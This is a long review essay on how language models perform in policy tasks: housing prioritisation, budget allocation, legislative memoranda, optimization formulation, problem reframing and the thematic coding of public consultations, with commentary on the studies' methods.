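In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the answers of 1,584 households to two small language models, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek. In the prompt, they described emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They mentioned that services consider need and available resources, then asked which of two households to prioritize for transitional housing. The prompt did not define need or explain what the housing was supposed to achieve. They combined thousands of these choices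 into a ranking, and ran the whole process twice with each model.

Each model's two rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the Llama model's rankings agreed at 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. The DeepSeek model's rankings agreed at 0.48 and 0.28 for the first two groups but only 0.03 for young people. The researchers estimated that living in a car moved single adults slightly up in one of the Llama model's rankings and slightly down in the other. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings.

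Neither model came close to matching the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Critics say the official scores are biased and oversimplify people's needs, and in St. Louis they did little to predict which families and young people caseworkers helped. But the official scores came from a political process, so people know what they are meant to measure and can argue for changing them.

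Pokharel and colleagues had to keep the households' data on their own computers, so they used small models for the rankings. They also tested eight models, most of them larger, on ten pairs of households whose data were already public. In one version of the test, the models saw only a forecast of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Seven models mostly favored the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the higher-risk one.

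A service can defensibly give its scarcest help either to the people most likely to succeed with it or to the people in most danger without it. But St. Louis had already chosen to put the most vulnerable first, and most of the models quite consistently did the opposite. An official who ran such a model twice and got the same answer would be reassured, but would not learn that it was serving the wrong objective. When the models were given facts about the households instead of forecasts, they usually gave the same answer each time for a given pair, but favored the riskier household in some pairs and the safer one in others. Laypeople had done much the same in an earlier study.

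### Dividing a national budget

A budget gives each policy area a weight, because money spent on housing cannot also go to pensions. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. The prompt gave the size of each budget and described the country's main problems, but it did not specify what the spending should achieve. Each model answered six times for each country.

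| Area | Average share in the models' budgets | Approximate share in European social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% (Spain), 14.1% (Germany) | 40–45% |
| Health | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Children and family | about 6% | 8–10% |
| Employment | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | about 9% | 1–3% |

The models also differed. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 percent of the budget in both countries, while Claude gave them 25.6 percent in Spain and 19.7 percent in Germany, so a minister's choice of model could triple the suggested pension budget in Spain. The developer's country did not explain the differences, since the two most similar budgets came from Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. Some answers also changed from run to run. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent, whereas Claude's share for Spanish pensions stayed between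 24 and 26 percent.

The gap between the models' allocations and real spending is smaller than the table suggests, because the European shares add up to nearly 100 percent without education, which the models had to fund from the same total. Comparing ratios between areas avoids this problem and still shows some gap. European governments spend roughly one and a half times as much on pensions as on health, while the models on average spent less on pensions than on health.

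Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but their prompt could have had the same effect. It described a housing crisis and youth unemployment in Spain and housing shortages in German cities. It also mentioned aging populations, so it cannot fully explain the result.

The paper treats the difference between the models' budgets and real ones as a bias, but someone who thinks Spain neglects housing might call it good advice. The stronger objection is that the models' budgets would break existing commitments. Governments have promised pensions to people who have paid for them over decades, and no finance minister can cut them by two thirds next year. An experienced budget official would treat most of that money as already committed, but the prompt did not mention those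 commitments.

### Supplying the reasons for a law

When legislators explain why they propose a law, they also state its objectives. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether models could work out those explanations from the law alone. They gave six models the text of 15 Romanian legislative changes and asked for the official memorandum most likely to accompany each one. Another language model scored how closely each result matched the real memorandum, from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged just over 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

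The models did best on laws that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53. Such laws and the reasons for them follow familiar templates. The lowest average, 3.93, was for politically unusual proposals, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution. For these, the models gave plausible general reasons that did not match the legislators' own. Claude Haiku tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

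The real difference may be larger than the drop from 4.53 to 3.93, because the model that did the scoring never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer answers higher scores. Fifteen laws are also too few to measure the difference well. The memoranda record only the reasons legislators chose to publish, so a high score means that a model can write the reasons a legislator would publish, which may not be why the legislator wants the law.

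A language model will probably describe the purpose of a routine bill correctly, but for a bill that came out of a local bargain, it may give a respectable purpose that nobody had in mind. This is difficult for a member of parliament's staff because both answers look equally official.

### From a written brief to an optimization model

An optimization program, called a solver, needs a complete formulation, so a language model that prepares a problem for it has to fill every gap in the brief. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of this work, describes the usual process. The language model turns the brief into mathematics and then into code, which the solver runs. If the run fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. The solver can often guarantee that it has found the best answer to the problem as written, but the guarantee is of little use if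 the formulation is wrong. The survey therefore identifies correct formulation as the central challenge.

*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a formulation into five parts: sets, parameters, variables, an objective and constraints. Suppose the council has $2 million for cool rooms next summer. It sends the model a list of 40 buildings with their running costs, a map, and the number of people over 75 in each neighborhood, and asks which buildings to open.

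| Part | What the model might write | What the brief left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | Buildings j and neighborhoods i | Whether people under 75 and people without homes count |
| Parameters | Cost cⱼ, residents over 75 pᵢ, and a walking limit of 500 meters | How far an old person will walk in the heat |
| Variables | xⱼ = 1 if building j opens and 0 if not; yᵢ = 1 if neighborhood i has an open building within the limit and 0 if not | Whether the city could open a building only at night, or drive people there |
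| Objective | Maximize the sum of pᵢyᵢ | Whether to count residents within reach, visitors or deaths averted |
| Constraints | The sum of cⱼxⱼ is at most $2 million; yᵢ is at most the number of open buildings near i | Whether every district must have a cool room |

Each entry in the middle column is reasonable, and together they determine most of the framing. The council never specified the walking limit. The variables exclude taxis and night openings from the options. The objective uses the number of residents within reach as a proxy for lives saved.

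The choice of weights is a decision about fairness, but it is the hardest choice for an official to see because the weights don't appear in the formulation. The formula counts each resident once, which gives everyone a weight of 1. Suppose there is money for one more building. A library would serve 900 old people, and a school would serve 500 in a district where heat kills old people at three times the rate in the library's district. The formula picks the library. If the model had weighted residents by their risk, the formula would have picked the school, by 1,500 to 900.

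Running the code helps with other kinds of mistakes, because error messages and impossible results show that something is wrong. Luo and colleagues found that the average score of one Qwen model, an open model from China, rose from 46 percent with a single attempt to 65 percent when it could run its code, see the result and revise. But the version that picks the library runs without problems, so the output doesn't prompt the model to revise it.

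A careful adviser would ask the council about these gaps first. *From Large Language Models and Optimization to Decision Optimization CoPilot* (Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which the researchers played a manager choosing sites for bicycle rental hubs. The brief had two goals, to attract as many users as possible and to reduce driving in the city, but did not specify how to weigh them. ChatGPT asked some sensible questions, but it wrote a mathematical formulation before it understood the problem. It then asked the manager to confirm the formulation, which few managers could do.

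The researchers also gave ChatGPT a precise description of the problem of where to put vaccination clinics. In one of five attempts, it left out a term that the objective function needed to assign residents to clinics by area. The researchers thought a novice would struggle to notice the omission. A commissioner who signs off on a model's formulation may struggle too, so a signature would not show that anyone had checked the formulation properly, only that someone had seen it.

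One method that Luo and colleagues tested could help here, although they designed it to improve accuracy. The model writes the five parts in a separate record before it writes any code, and updates the record when it revises any of them. This raised the scores of some models but not others. The record would give a council a short list of choices to question, provided someone translated it into ordinary language.

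### How accurate the formulations are

Models do well when the brief is complete. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on three sets of problems that experts had checked and corrected. It got 82 to 88 percent right on the first attempt and 83 to 90 percent after five rounds with feedback from the solver. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Small models that an organization can run on its own computers do less well. Among the models of up to 27 billion parameters that Luo and colleagues tested, the best averaged about 73 percent over nine sets of problems. The sets vary greatly in difficulty, and one smaller model scored 93 percent on its best set and 34 percent on its worst.

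These tests assume that someone has already written a good brief. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, tested what models do with an incomplete one. They started with 100 complete problems and removed some of the facts about objectives, constraints or rules, such as whether a delivery driver must return to the depot. The models could question a simulated user, who knew the missing facts but answered only what the models asked. A run counted as a success if the model asked about every important missing fact before it declared itself ready.

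Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, succeeded in 58 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 45 percent when it had to offer the user a choice of answers. The models also made silent assumptions, treating a missing fact as settled without checking it. Opus made a little over four per ten runs, and the weakest model made about seven. Recent models therefore still fill gaps without asking, as GPT-4o Mini did.

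Most of the models asked only two to four questions before they stopped. Ge and colleagues also built a system that kept a running list of unresolved gaps and tied each question to one of them. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 51 to 68 percent in the multiple-choice version, but also raised the number of questions from about two to ten. When the model could ask questions in its own words, the gain was smaller and the system still stopped too early in 41 percent of runs. An agency that expects a first draft in 20 minutes might not have time for ten questions, though a council planning for next summer could spare it.

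### Why these tests cannot settle a contested objective

To mark thousands of answers automatically, researchers need a correct answer for each problem. Zhang and colleagues compare the value of the objective function that a model's program prints, ẑ, with the value in the answer key, z*, and accept it if

|ẑ − z*| / (|z*| + 1) < 10⁻⁶

Grading against an answer key works for a factory that wants to minimize a known cost. But if the question is which of the council's three heat plans averts the most deaths, a model could output 10, 360 or about 175, depending on the time span and the discount rate. The answer key can contain only one of these numbers, so the test would mark two defensible framings as errors. A model that responded with a question about which period the council had in mind would also fail, because tests like Luo and colleagues' count a missing answer as a failure.

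Researchers can avoid the problem by rewriting unclear questions, as good test design requires. Zhang and colleagues found that between 41 and 51 percent of the items in the three original sets needed correcting or clarifying. After these revisions, the same small model's accuracy rose from 40–60 percent to 70–90 percent. Many of the original items were wrong or lacked data, so the new scores are a better measure of mathematical skill. But where a question was ambiguous, the experts who clarified it made a choice that the model would otherwise have made, and no one does this for a policy brief before the model receives it.

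A matching number does not prove that the formulations match, either. *SAILOR* (2026), which tests whether a system can recover missing costs, capacities and penalties, points out that different sets of numbers can produce the same objective value. Two programs could both report 900 residents served while opening different buildings. Such mismatches may be rare for clear problems, since Zhang and colleagues checked 30 answers with matching values and found all 30 formulations correct. A matching value is less reliable evidence when the weights are missing.

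Tests with incomplete briefs come closer to policy work, but they still depend on a right answer that is hidden from the model. The simulated user in Ge and colleagues' study always knows whether the driver must return to the depot. A council may not have decided whether it cares more about the whole city or the poorest district, and its members may disagree. In that case, the model can't learn the council's objective by asking more questions, because the council hasn't chosen one.

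Counting silent assumptions is more promising, because researchers could do it without an answer key. They could give a model the cool-room brief and check whether it disclosed how it had weighted residents, whatever weights it used. They would still need a list of choices a model should disclose, and the people who wrote it could overlook some of the same things as the council.

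## Can AI help people see a policy problem in more ways?

A language model might identify something that every member of the council has overlooked, because it has been trained on text about far more places and policies than any of them could study. Kanders (2026) reports in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* that government teams often begin with a narrow set of familiar options, drawn from the department's own history, domestic precedent and organizations the team already knows.

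Kanders works on Policy Atlas, an AI tool for finding and summarizing policy evidence from around the world. Nesta, a British innovation charity, built it and has tested it with 40 officials at the Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office, all working on live policy questions. They mostly valued it for orienting themselves quickly, finding relevant evidence and comparing what other countries or regions had tried. A research officer at the health department said it had saved a lot of time on an urgent request, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

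If a council's staff need a day to weigh each policy option, an AI tool that finds twelve options instead of four adds eight days of work. A team in a hurry will drop some options after reading only their summaries, so its choice will depend partly on how the tool wrote those summaries.

Nesta gathered the feedback on its own tool, Policy Atlas, through usage data, chat channels and short interviews. The officials evidently liked the tool, but Nesta did not compare the lists that teams drew up with and without it, so it is not known whether the tool led them to consider more options.

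More options may not mean more framings, either. If the council asks what other cities do about heat, it might learn about reflective roofs, shaded bus stops and daily phone calls to old people who live alone. The roofs and bus stops fit the idea that the city is too hot. The phone calls imply, in Bacchi's terms, that the problem is isolation, and a council member might notice this. But a search for heat policies would probably miss a burglary prevention program that lets people sleep with their windows open.

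### Tests of reframing

In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model helps people see a problem differently. They recruited online 456 people with design experience and kept the 280 who passed their quality checks. They gave each person one of three everyday problems, such as how a growing office can keep its tradition of eating together when people disagree about where to go. They then asked for the two most novel and useful ways of seeing the problem.

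One group worked without AI. The other three used GPT-4o, which Shin and colleagues describe as the best public model in August 2024:

- In the direct group, people pressed a button and got finished framings.
- In the free-form group, they talked to ChatGPT however they liked.
- In the structured group, the model worked through a nine-step method by the design researcher Kees Dorst, which includes asking who else has a stake in the problem.

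Fifteen designers with a good understanding of reframing then rated each person's favorite framing, without knowing how the person had produced it. Their ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between people who had used AI and people who had not, or among the four groups. The AI users thought the model had helped, giving it average scores of 61 to 65 out of 100. But 93 of the 218 users reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not novel.

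The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o. A bigger limitation for a council is that the raters judged only one framing per person, so the results could not distinguish someone who considered ten framings and submitted the best from someone who considered two. People in the direct and free-form groups mentioned more varied perspectives more often than any other benefit, but the experiment did not measure whether they were right. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged people to discard weak framings rather than look for a wider range.

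They also conclude that AI widens the gap between skilled and unskilled designers. Among the AI users, those who did well on a quiz about reframing wrote framings that raters found about 13 percent more novel. The people who worked without AI showed no significant gap, but there were only 62 of them, so a gap of the same size could easily have gone undetected.

Sabbah and Li (2025), of City St George's, University of London, make a more hopeful argument in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*. They point out that people tend to settle for the first definition of a problem that seems good enough, while a model can search more material and keep offering alternatives. They propose that the model flag possible problems, people decide which are worth solving, and both work on the definition. The model would then test the definition by simulating the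 people affected.

Their evidence is two illustrations with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one, a fictitious company asks why people are abandoning its app. The model's first explanation is a cluttered screen, and further requests lead to a broader one, that the app demands too much mental effort. After the model simulates 30 customers, the company prefers a different framing, that the app connects poorly to other tools. Since the same model generated the framings and simulated the customers, the simulated customers' preference is weak evidence of what real customers think.

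The other illustration is a real case that Dorst had analyzed, violence in the Kings Cross district of Sydney. The authorities there came to treat the area as if it were hosting a music festival, with measures covering transport, public infrastructure and entertainment. Sabbah and Li asked o3-mini for one perspective after another. It produced "complex urban dynamics", "socio-environmental interactions", media narratives and a "dynamic urban laboratory". Its output resembled the authorities' approach only after Sabbah and Li suggested a music festival.

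The model's four labels sound different, but none of them suggests what a city could do on a Saturday night. The festival comparison does, because a festival organizer knows that thousands of people will need something to do and a way to get home. Dorst had published his analysis by 2015, so the model may well have seen it in training, yet it did not offer this comparison. Sabbah and Li call their examples anecdotal, but the Kings Cross case suggests that a model can develop an unusual framing once a person has thought of it. This would be useful to a council that already has such a framing.

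### From documents and interviews to causal maps

AI can also help by recording the framings people already have. In participatory modeling, analysts build a model with people who know the problem or live with it. They often start by drawing a causal map, in which arrows run from causes to effects, much like the maps Eden made from interviews. Making one usually takes workshops or a lot of reading. The 2025 review *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* suggests that language models could help draft such maps from field notes or what stakeholders say.

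In *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs from texts*, White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025) explain how to do this with ChatGPT. They wrote it for CECAN, a British center that studies how to evaluate complex policies. The analyst first converts a document to plain text, which in some of their tests doubled the number of causal links the model found. The analyst then submits that single document with a prompt, and the model returns a table of causes and effects. The analyst cleans the table and loads it into mapping software.

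The guidance has several warnings about what can go wrong:

- The model may invent a link, so the analyst should check each one against the passage it came from.
- If the prompt mentions how many links to expect, the model may treat the number as a quota and add a second list to fill it.
- The same factor may appear under several names, such as "increase in UK petrol consumption" and "higher aggregate consumption of petroleum fuel".
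- The list changes from one attempt to the next, so the analyst should try the prompt several times and keep a copy of the whole conversation.

In White and Barbrook-Johnson's example, ChatGPT found 109 factors in a paper on electric vehicles. They removed 19 duplicates and 5 errors, which left 85 factors and 83 links. Connecting 85 factors takes at least 84 links, so the map must be in two or more separate pieces. If it is in exactly two, it contains no loops. Loops, such as the one between air conditioning and hot streets, are a major reason to draw a map. They did not test whether ChatGPT can identify feedback loops or tell a cause from a correlation. They call the maps preliminary and want analysts to use them as a starting point for work with stakeholders.

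They also avoid asking the model to suggest factors, because its suggestions could reproduce prejudices in its training data. The map should therefore contain only factors mentioned in the documents, and its breadth depends on which documents the analyst chooses. Engineers' reports would give the council a map of factors such as roofs, power lines and temperatures. Letters from tenants might add burglars, landlords and electricity bills. A model can process 300 letters, one at a time, while few workshops have room for 300 people. This could be the most practical way for AI to widen a framing, as long as the analyst includes the letters.

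Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) go further, with a four-step procedure for environmental and social planning that turns a description in ordinary language into a working simulation. First, a language model turns the description into a list of variables, uncertainties and objectives. Second, it works out how different stakeholders would see the problem and gives each their own decisions and objectives, with instructions not to merge these into a weighted sum. Third, it combines the perspectives into one model of the problem, and fourth, it writes the program. People check the result at every step.

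They tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute its lake, and beyond a certain level of pollution the lake cannot recover. The other, which they described once in full and once briefly, concerns a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They ran each version four times. The first step needed fewer than one correction on average with a full description, but 4.5 with the brief one. Combining the perspectives never needed correction. The code for the lake problem needed 2.5 corrections on average, and its errors included miscalculating the pollution level beyond which the lake cannot recover.

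These results measure how faithfully the model reproduced a problem that the researchers had already defined. They provide much less evidence about whether it can find perspectives that people miss, although Pei and colleagues list this among the procedure's strengths. To keep the runs comparable, they chose the two perspectives on the lake themselves, those of the local community and an environmental regulator. Given only those names, the model suggested that the regulator could cap emissions, tax them or remove pollution from the lake. Nobody tested whether it would identify other perspectives, such as those of a fishing club or a village downstream.

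Pei and colleagues rejected the slower "Thinking" version of ChatGPT 5.2 partly because it kept adding components that were not in the description, which they considered unnecessary complexity. That was sensible for a faithful translation, but a council that wanted to know what it had left out of its description might have preferred the slower version. No real stakeholders took part, so the study cannot show whether residents would have recognized their own problem in the result.

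### Will everyone get the same framings?

Even if a model widens each team's view, it could narrow the range of views across a whole government. Suppose ten cities work on heat deaths separately, and each has a 5 percent chance of realizing that isolation is part of the problem. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same list from a model, which has a 10 percent chance of including isolation. Each city is now twice as likely to think of it, but the chance that any of them does has dropped to 10 percent. This is an extreme case, since models do not give everyone the same list, and the effect in practice depends on how close real use comes to it.

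In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models had become an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 81 percent of the answers, but they also found many rarer ideas and no second large group.

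Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how Jiang's team measured similarity. The original paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and almost any two answers on the same topic will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas. Jiang's pairs still counted as highly similar two to three times as often as those pairs, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. People have also called time a river since antiquity, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to test whether models converge more than people do.

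In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors in English for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some received ideas from GPT-4o, and some thought of their own metaphor and used GPT-4o only to help explain it. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a lower score means a more varied group.

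| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| With ideas from AI | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| With their own ideas and AI's help explaining them | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideas from AI made the metaphors more alike, and the extra variety from non-native speakers was no longer detectable. When people supplied the ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as they were without AI, though the wording of the explanations became more uniform. This supports Simon and Siebert's recommendation that people write their own list of objectives before they see the model's.

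Individuals may have little reason to follow that order. Independent readers rated the metaphors written with AI's ideas as more fitting and better explained, so the ideas helped individual writers even as the group's metaphors became less varied. Officials have a similar incentive, because a minister judges the memo they submit and never sees that other departments have framed their problems the same way. The comparison has limits, since writing a metaphor about a boring class takes a minute, while a policy problem comes with documents, colleagues and a budget.

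Evidence closer to policy suggests that models also lean in a particular direction. *DOCKET* (2026) compares model-written and human-written comments on proposed US regulations. By default, the models followed the procedural and economic framing that industry and government commenters use, and they sided against safety, health and environmental claims more often. They also spread their arguments evenly over all of a rule's provisions, while people concentrated on a few. If many agencies used such models to anticipate objections, they might all prepare for complaints about cost and miss the one provision that worries residents.

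Better prompts help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could be due to chance. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer gain. The model's ideas fell into about 23 categories when it adopted creative personas and 19 when it did not.

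That improves on the model's default, but it does not make the model as varied as a group of people. Dong and Yakura gave three models personas based on the backgrounds of their human writers, and every simulated group was less varied than every human one. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about three quarters of the variety of the people who wrote without AI. Raising the models' randomness narrowed the gap, but the only setting that narrowed it much further turned one word in seven into gibberish.

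Another remedy is to ask several models. *Argument Collapse* (2026) tested this on public debates, using prompts that asked for a range of answers. For one GPT model, 45 percent of the main arguments were unique, compared with 65 percent for human writers in the same debates. Five models together recovered 74 percent of the arguments people had made. They found 98 percent of the arguments made by several people, but only 68 percent of those made by just one. The models were most likely to miss specific, narrow proposals.

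A council that consults five models will therefore probably hear about trees, cool rooms and air conditioning. It is less likely to hear that one building's elevator stops working on hot afternoons. A resident could tell the council this, but it may not be written down anywhere.

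## Who chooses the categories when AI reads evidence and public comments?

Suppose the resident does write to the council about her elevator, in a public consultation that draws 1,000 replies. The council members will read a summary that lists the main themes and how many people raised each one, instead of every reply. If the summary counts her letter under "building maintenance", they will not learn that some people cannot get to a cool room.

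Sorting can also change which argument looks most important. Suppose 240 people ask for more trees, 150 are afraid to open their windows at night, 130 have landlords who forbid air conditioners, and 120 cannot pay for electricity. If each is a separate theme, trees come first. But if whoever sorts the replies combines the last three as "people cannot keep their homes cool", that theme comes first with 400. Both summaries sort every reply correctly, but the second makes housing look like the main concern instead of the streets.

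In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how states simplify complicated situations into standard categories so that they can administer them, and how those categories determine what is visible in the official record. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) draw on this idea in *When Models Disagree*, which tests what happens when language models sort public comments on a US regulation.

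### Four models read the same comments

The regulation covered which foods a store must stock before it can accept SNAP, the federal benefit that helps poorer Americans buy food. It affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients. Najera and colleagues gave 1,260 comments to four models. For each comment, they asked the models to identify whether the writer supported or opposed the rule and to summarize the main argument in one or two words. They worded the request in five ways, including a very short version and one that told the model to act as a senior policy analyst. They labeled 150 comments themselves to measure how accurately the models identified support and opposition.

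| Model | Average accuracy on support or opposition | Average number of themes | Range across the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 122–145 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3% | 162 | 122–190 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 93.5% | 232 | 204–274 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 196–288 |

All four models could tell supporters from opponents, and the best and worst differed in accuracy by only four or five comments out of 150. But GPT-5.4 produced 100 more themes than Mistral on average. An agency that picked the most accurate model would have picked the one with the fewest themes, probably without realizing it.

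More themes do not necessarily make a better summary, since many may cover only a comment or two. Najera and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the comments spread over the themes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of comments under theme i. GPT-5.4 and Gemini averaged about 6 bits, the same as 64 equally common themes would give. Mistral averaged 5.2 bits, the same as about 36 such themes. The models therefore differed in how they grouped the comments, not just in how many rare labels they used.

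To see whether two models found the same themes, the researchers compared their lists of theme labels using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of labels that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct labels across the two, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.13 when one model answered two different prompts, and only 0.03 when the models were different.

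As Najera and colleagues acknowledge, this measure compares the exact wording of the labels. If one list is "food access, cost, spoilage" and the other is "access to food, costs, spoilage", they share one of five distinct labels and score 0.2, although they make the same three points. The measure also gives a label that covers one comment the same weight as one that covers 300. The low scores therefore show that the wording of the lists differed, but officials might still have learned the same things from them.

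Differences in wording probably inflate another of the study's figures, which is that the four models split three or four ways over the main argument in 78 percent of comments. All four agreed in only 1.4 percent. In one such split, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and every model recorded that the writer opposed the rule, so an official would have got much the same message from any of them. Other disagreements were more serious. For one comment, three models recorded support, while Gemini recorded opposition and, under two of the prompts, cited the burden on retailers as the reason.

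### Giving the models an expert's list

An agency could reduce this variety by supplying its own categories. Najera and colleagues tried this with 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed from a sample of 303 of the comments. Three- or four-way splits fell from 78 to 12 percent, and full agreement rose to 30 percent.

The researchers argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. Models that must choose from 17 categories have fewer ways to differ than models that can write anything. The models also had to assign each comment to the one category that best fit its main point. A convenience store worker wrote that the store already stocked more fresh food than before, that benefit recipients were not its only customers, and that the required quantities would spoil. If a model chose the category for spoilage, the count would omit the other points.

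Even with the list, the models disagreed on 70 percent of the comments. Their categories matched the researchers' in only 41 to 70 percent of cases, and Mistral, the most accurate at identifying support and opposition, matched least often. Some mismatches may not be mistakes, because categories such as "nutrition", "health" and "access to healthy food" are hard to tell apart.

The list also frames the dispute by putting stores' problems with space, spoilage, equipment and distribution in separate categories, so each would rank lower than a single theme called "burden on small stores". Separating them makes sense because each might need a different remedy. But an official who saw only the top few themes could conclude that practical difficulties hardly came up.

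### What the human reader added

In a smaller study, a human annotator and the four models each labeled 40 comments. All five then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels, more than any model did. Twelve of the new labels used an idea a model had already suggested, and nine introduced a new one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels but introduced no new ideas, while Llama introduced 12, so the annotator was not the only source of new framings. The study did not measure which labels were better.

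A broader label can lose information. A trainee dietitian supported the rule because millions of families were in poor health for lack of money and access to healthy food. The annotator first labeled this argument "improves health of less-affluent people". After seeing a quotation that one of the models picked out, the annotator decided the label was too narrow and changed it to "improves population health outcomes". An official who read the second label would not know the letter was about poorer families.

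Another letter, from rural Wisconsin, received contradictory labels. Gemini first recorded that the rule "improves participant nutrition", while the annotator recorded that it would "accelerate food insecurity". At least one of these labels is probably a misreading, since they are hardly two framings of the same argument.

To count the new ideas, Najera and colleagues had to decide which labels meant the same thing. Their software grouped 150 labels into 52 clusters, but slightly different settings would have produced 66 or 36. They then merged clusters by hand until 34 remained, which reduced the number of Llama's 40 revised labels that counted as new from 20 to 12. The study is also limited to one regulation and one annotator.

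### Who is the author of a theme?

Turobov and Coyle (2026), of the University of Cambridge, think people decide on the themes during this kind of merging. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* describes four ways of reading 63 United Nations documents about AI. Three of these methods involved codes (short labels for passages of text) and themes (groups of related codes).

| How they read the documents | What it produced |
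|---|---|
| Five experts read them by hand | The standard for depth |
| A statistical model looked for words that often occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations |
| A custom version of ChatGPT followed a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later cut to nine |

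The scripted method analyzed each document separately, so its themes overlapped. Reducing 57 themes to nine took two more passes, one to merge themes and one to resolve overlaps. Although this method looked the most automatic, Turobov and Coyle wrote the criteria for these passes and checked the remaining themes against the quotations. They conclude that whoever writes the criteria "decides which themes exist" and is therefore the author of those themes. They add that a better model would not settle who should write the criteria.

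The argument is convincing where there are several sensible ways to merge themes. For example, police use of facial recognition could go under security or human rights, and a minister might respond differently to each. A limit of ten themes affects more than layout because it forces a person or an AI system to make choices like this.

The person who writes the criteria has only part of the control, though, because merging rules cannot recover an argument that the model failed to code. The experts noticed unquestioned assumptions in the documents, while the AI models missed important context. But all four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and sustainable development, so the choice of method and criteria probably matters most for less prominent subjects.

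### What the British government tested

Britain's Consult tool proposes themes based on all the replies to a question. Officials edit and approve the themes, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more of them. The government team that built the tool has published several evaluations, including two reports called *Consult Evaluation*. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the Incubator for AI (2025) tested it on one about disability benefits. The second test was larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 answers.

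The main measure was the F1 score, which compares Consult's themes for a reply with those a reviewer settled on:

F1 = 2 × (themes chosen by both) / (themes chosen by Consult + themes chosen by the reviewer)

If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer wants A and C, the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. The table also includes a review of the water industry, with figures from the press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and the team's list of evaluations, *Insights*.

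| Consultation | Replies the reviewer left unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

These results suggest that Consult is good at assigning replies to an approved list of themes. But the comparison with people in the benefits test favors the tool, because reviewers saw Consult's answer before they gave their own. Suppose two reviewers each change Consult's answers on 27 percent of the replies, the rate in that test, and choose their changes independently. Only about 53 percent of the replies will stay unchanged in both reviews, and the reviewers will agree on those and on any others they happen to change in the same way. Each could easily agree with Consult more often than with the other reviewer,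 even if Consult's answers were mediocre. A hurried reviewer who accepts everything also counts as agreeing with Consult, and the median review took 19 seconds.

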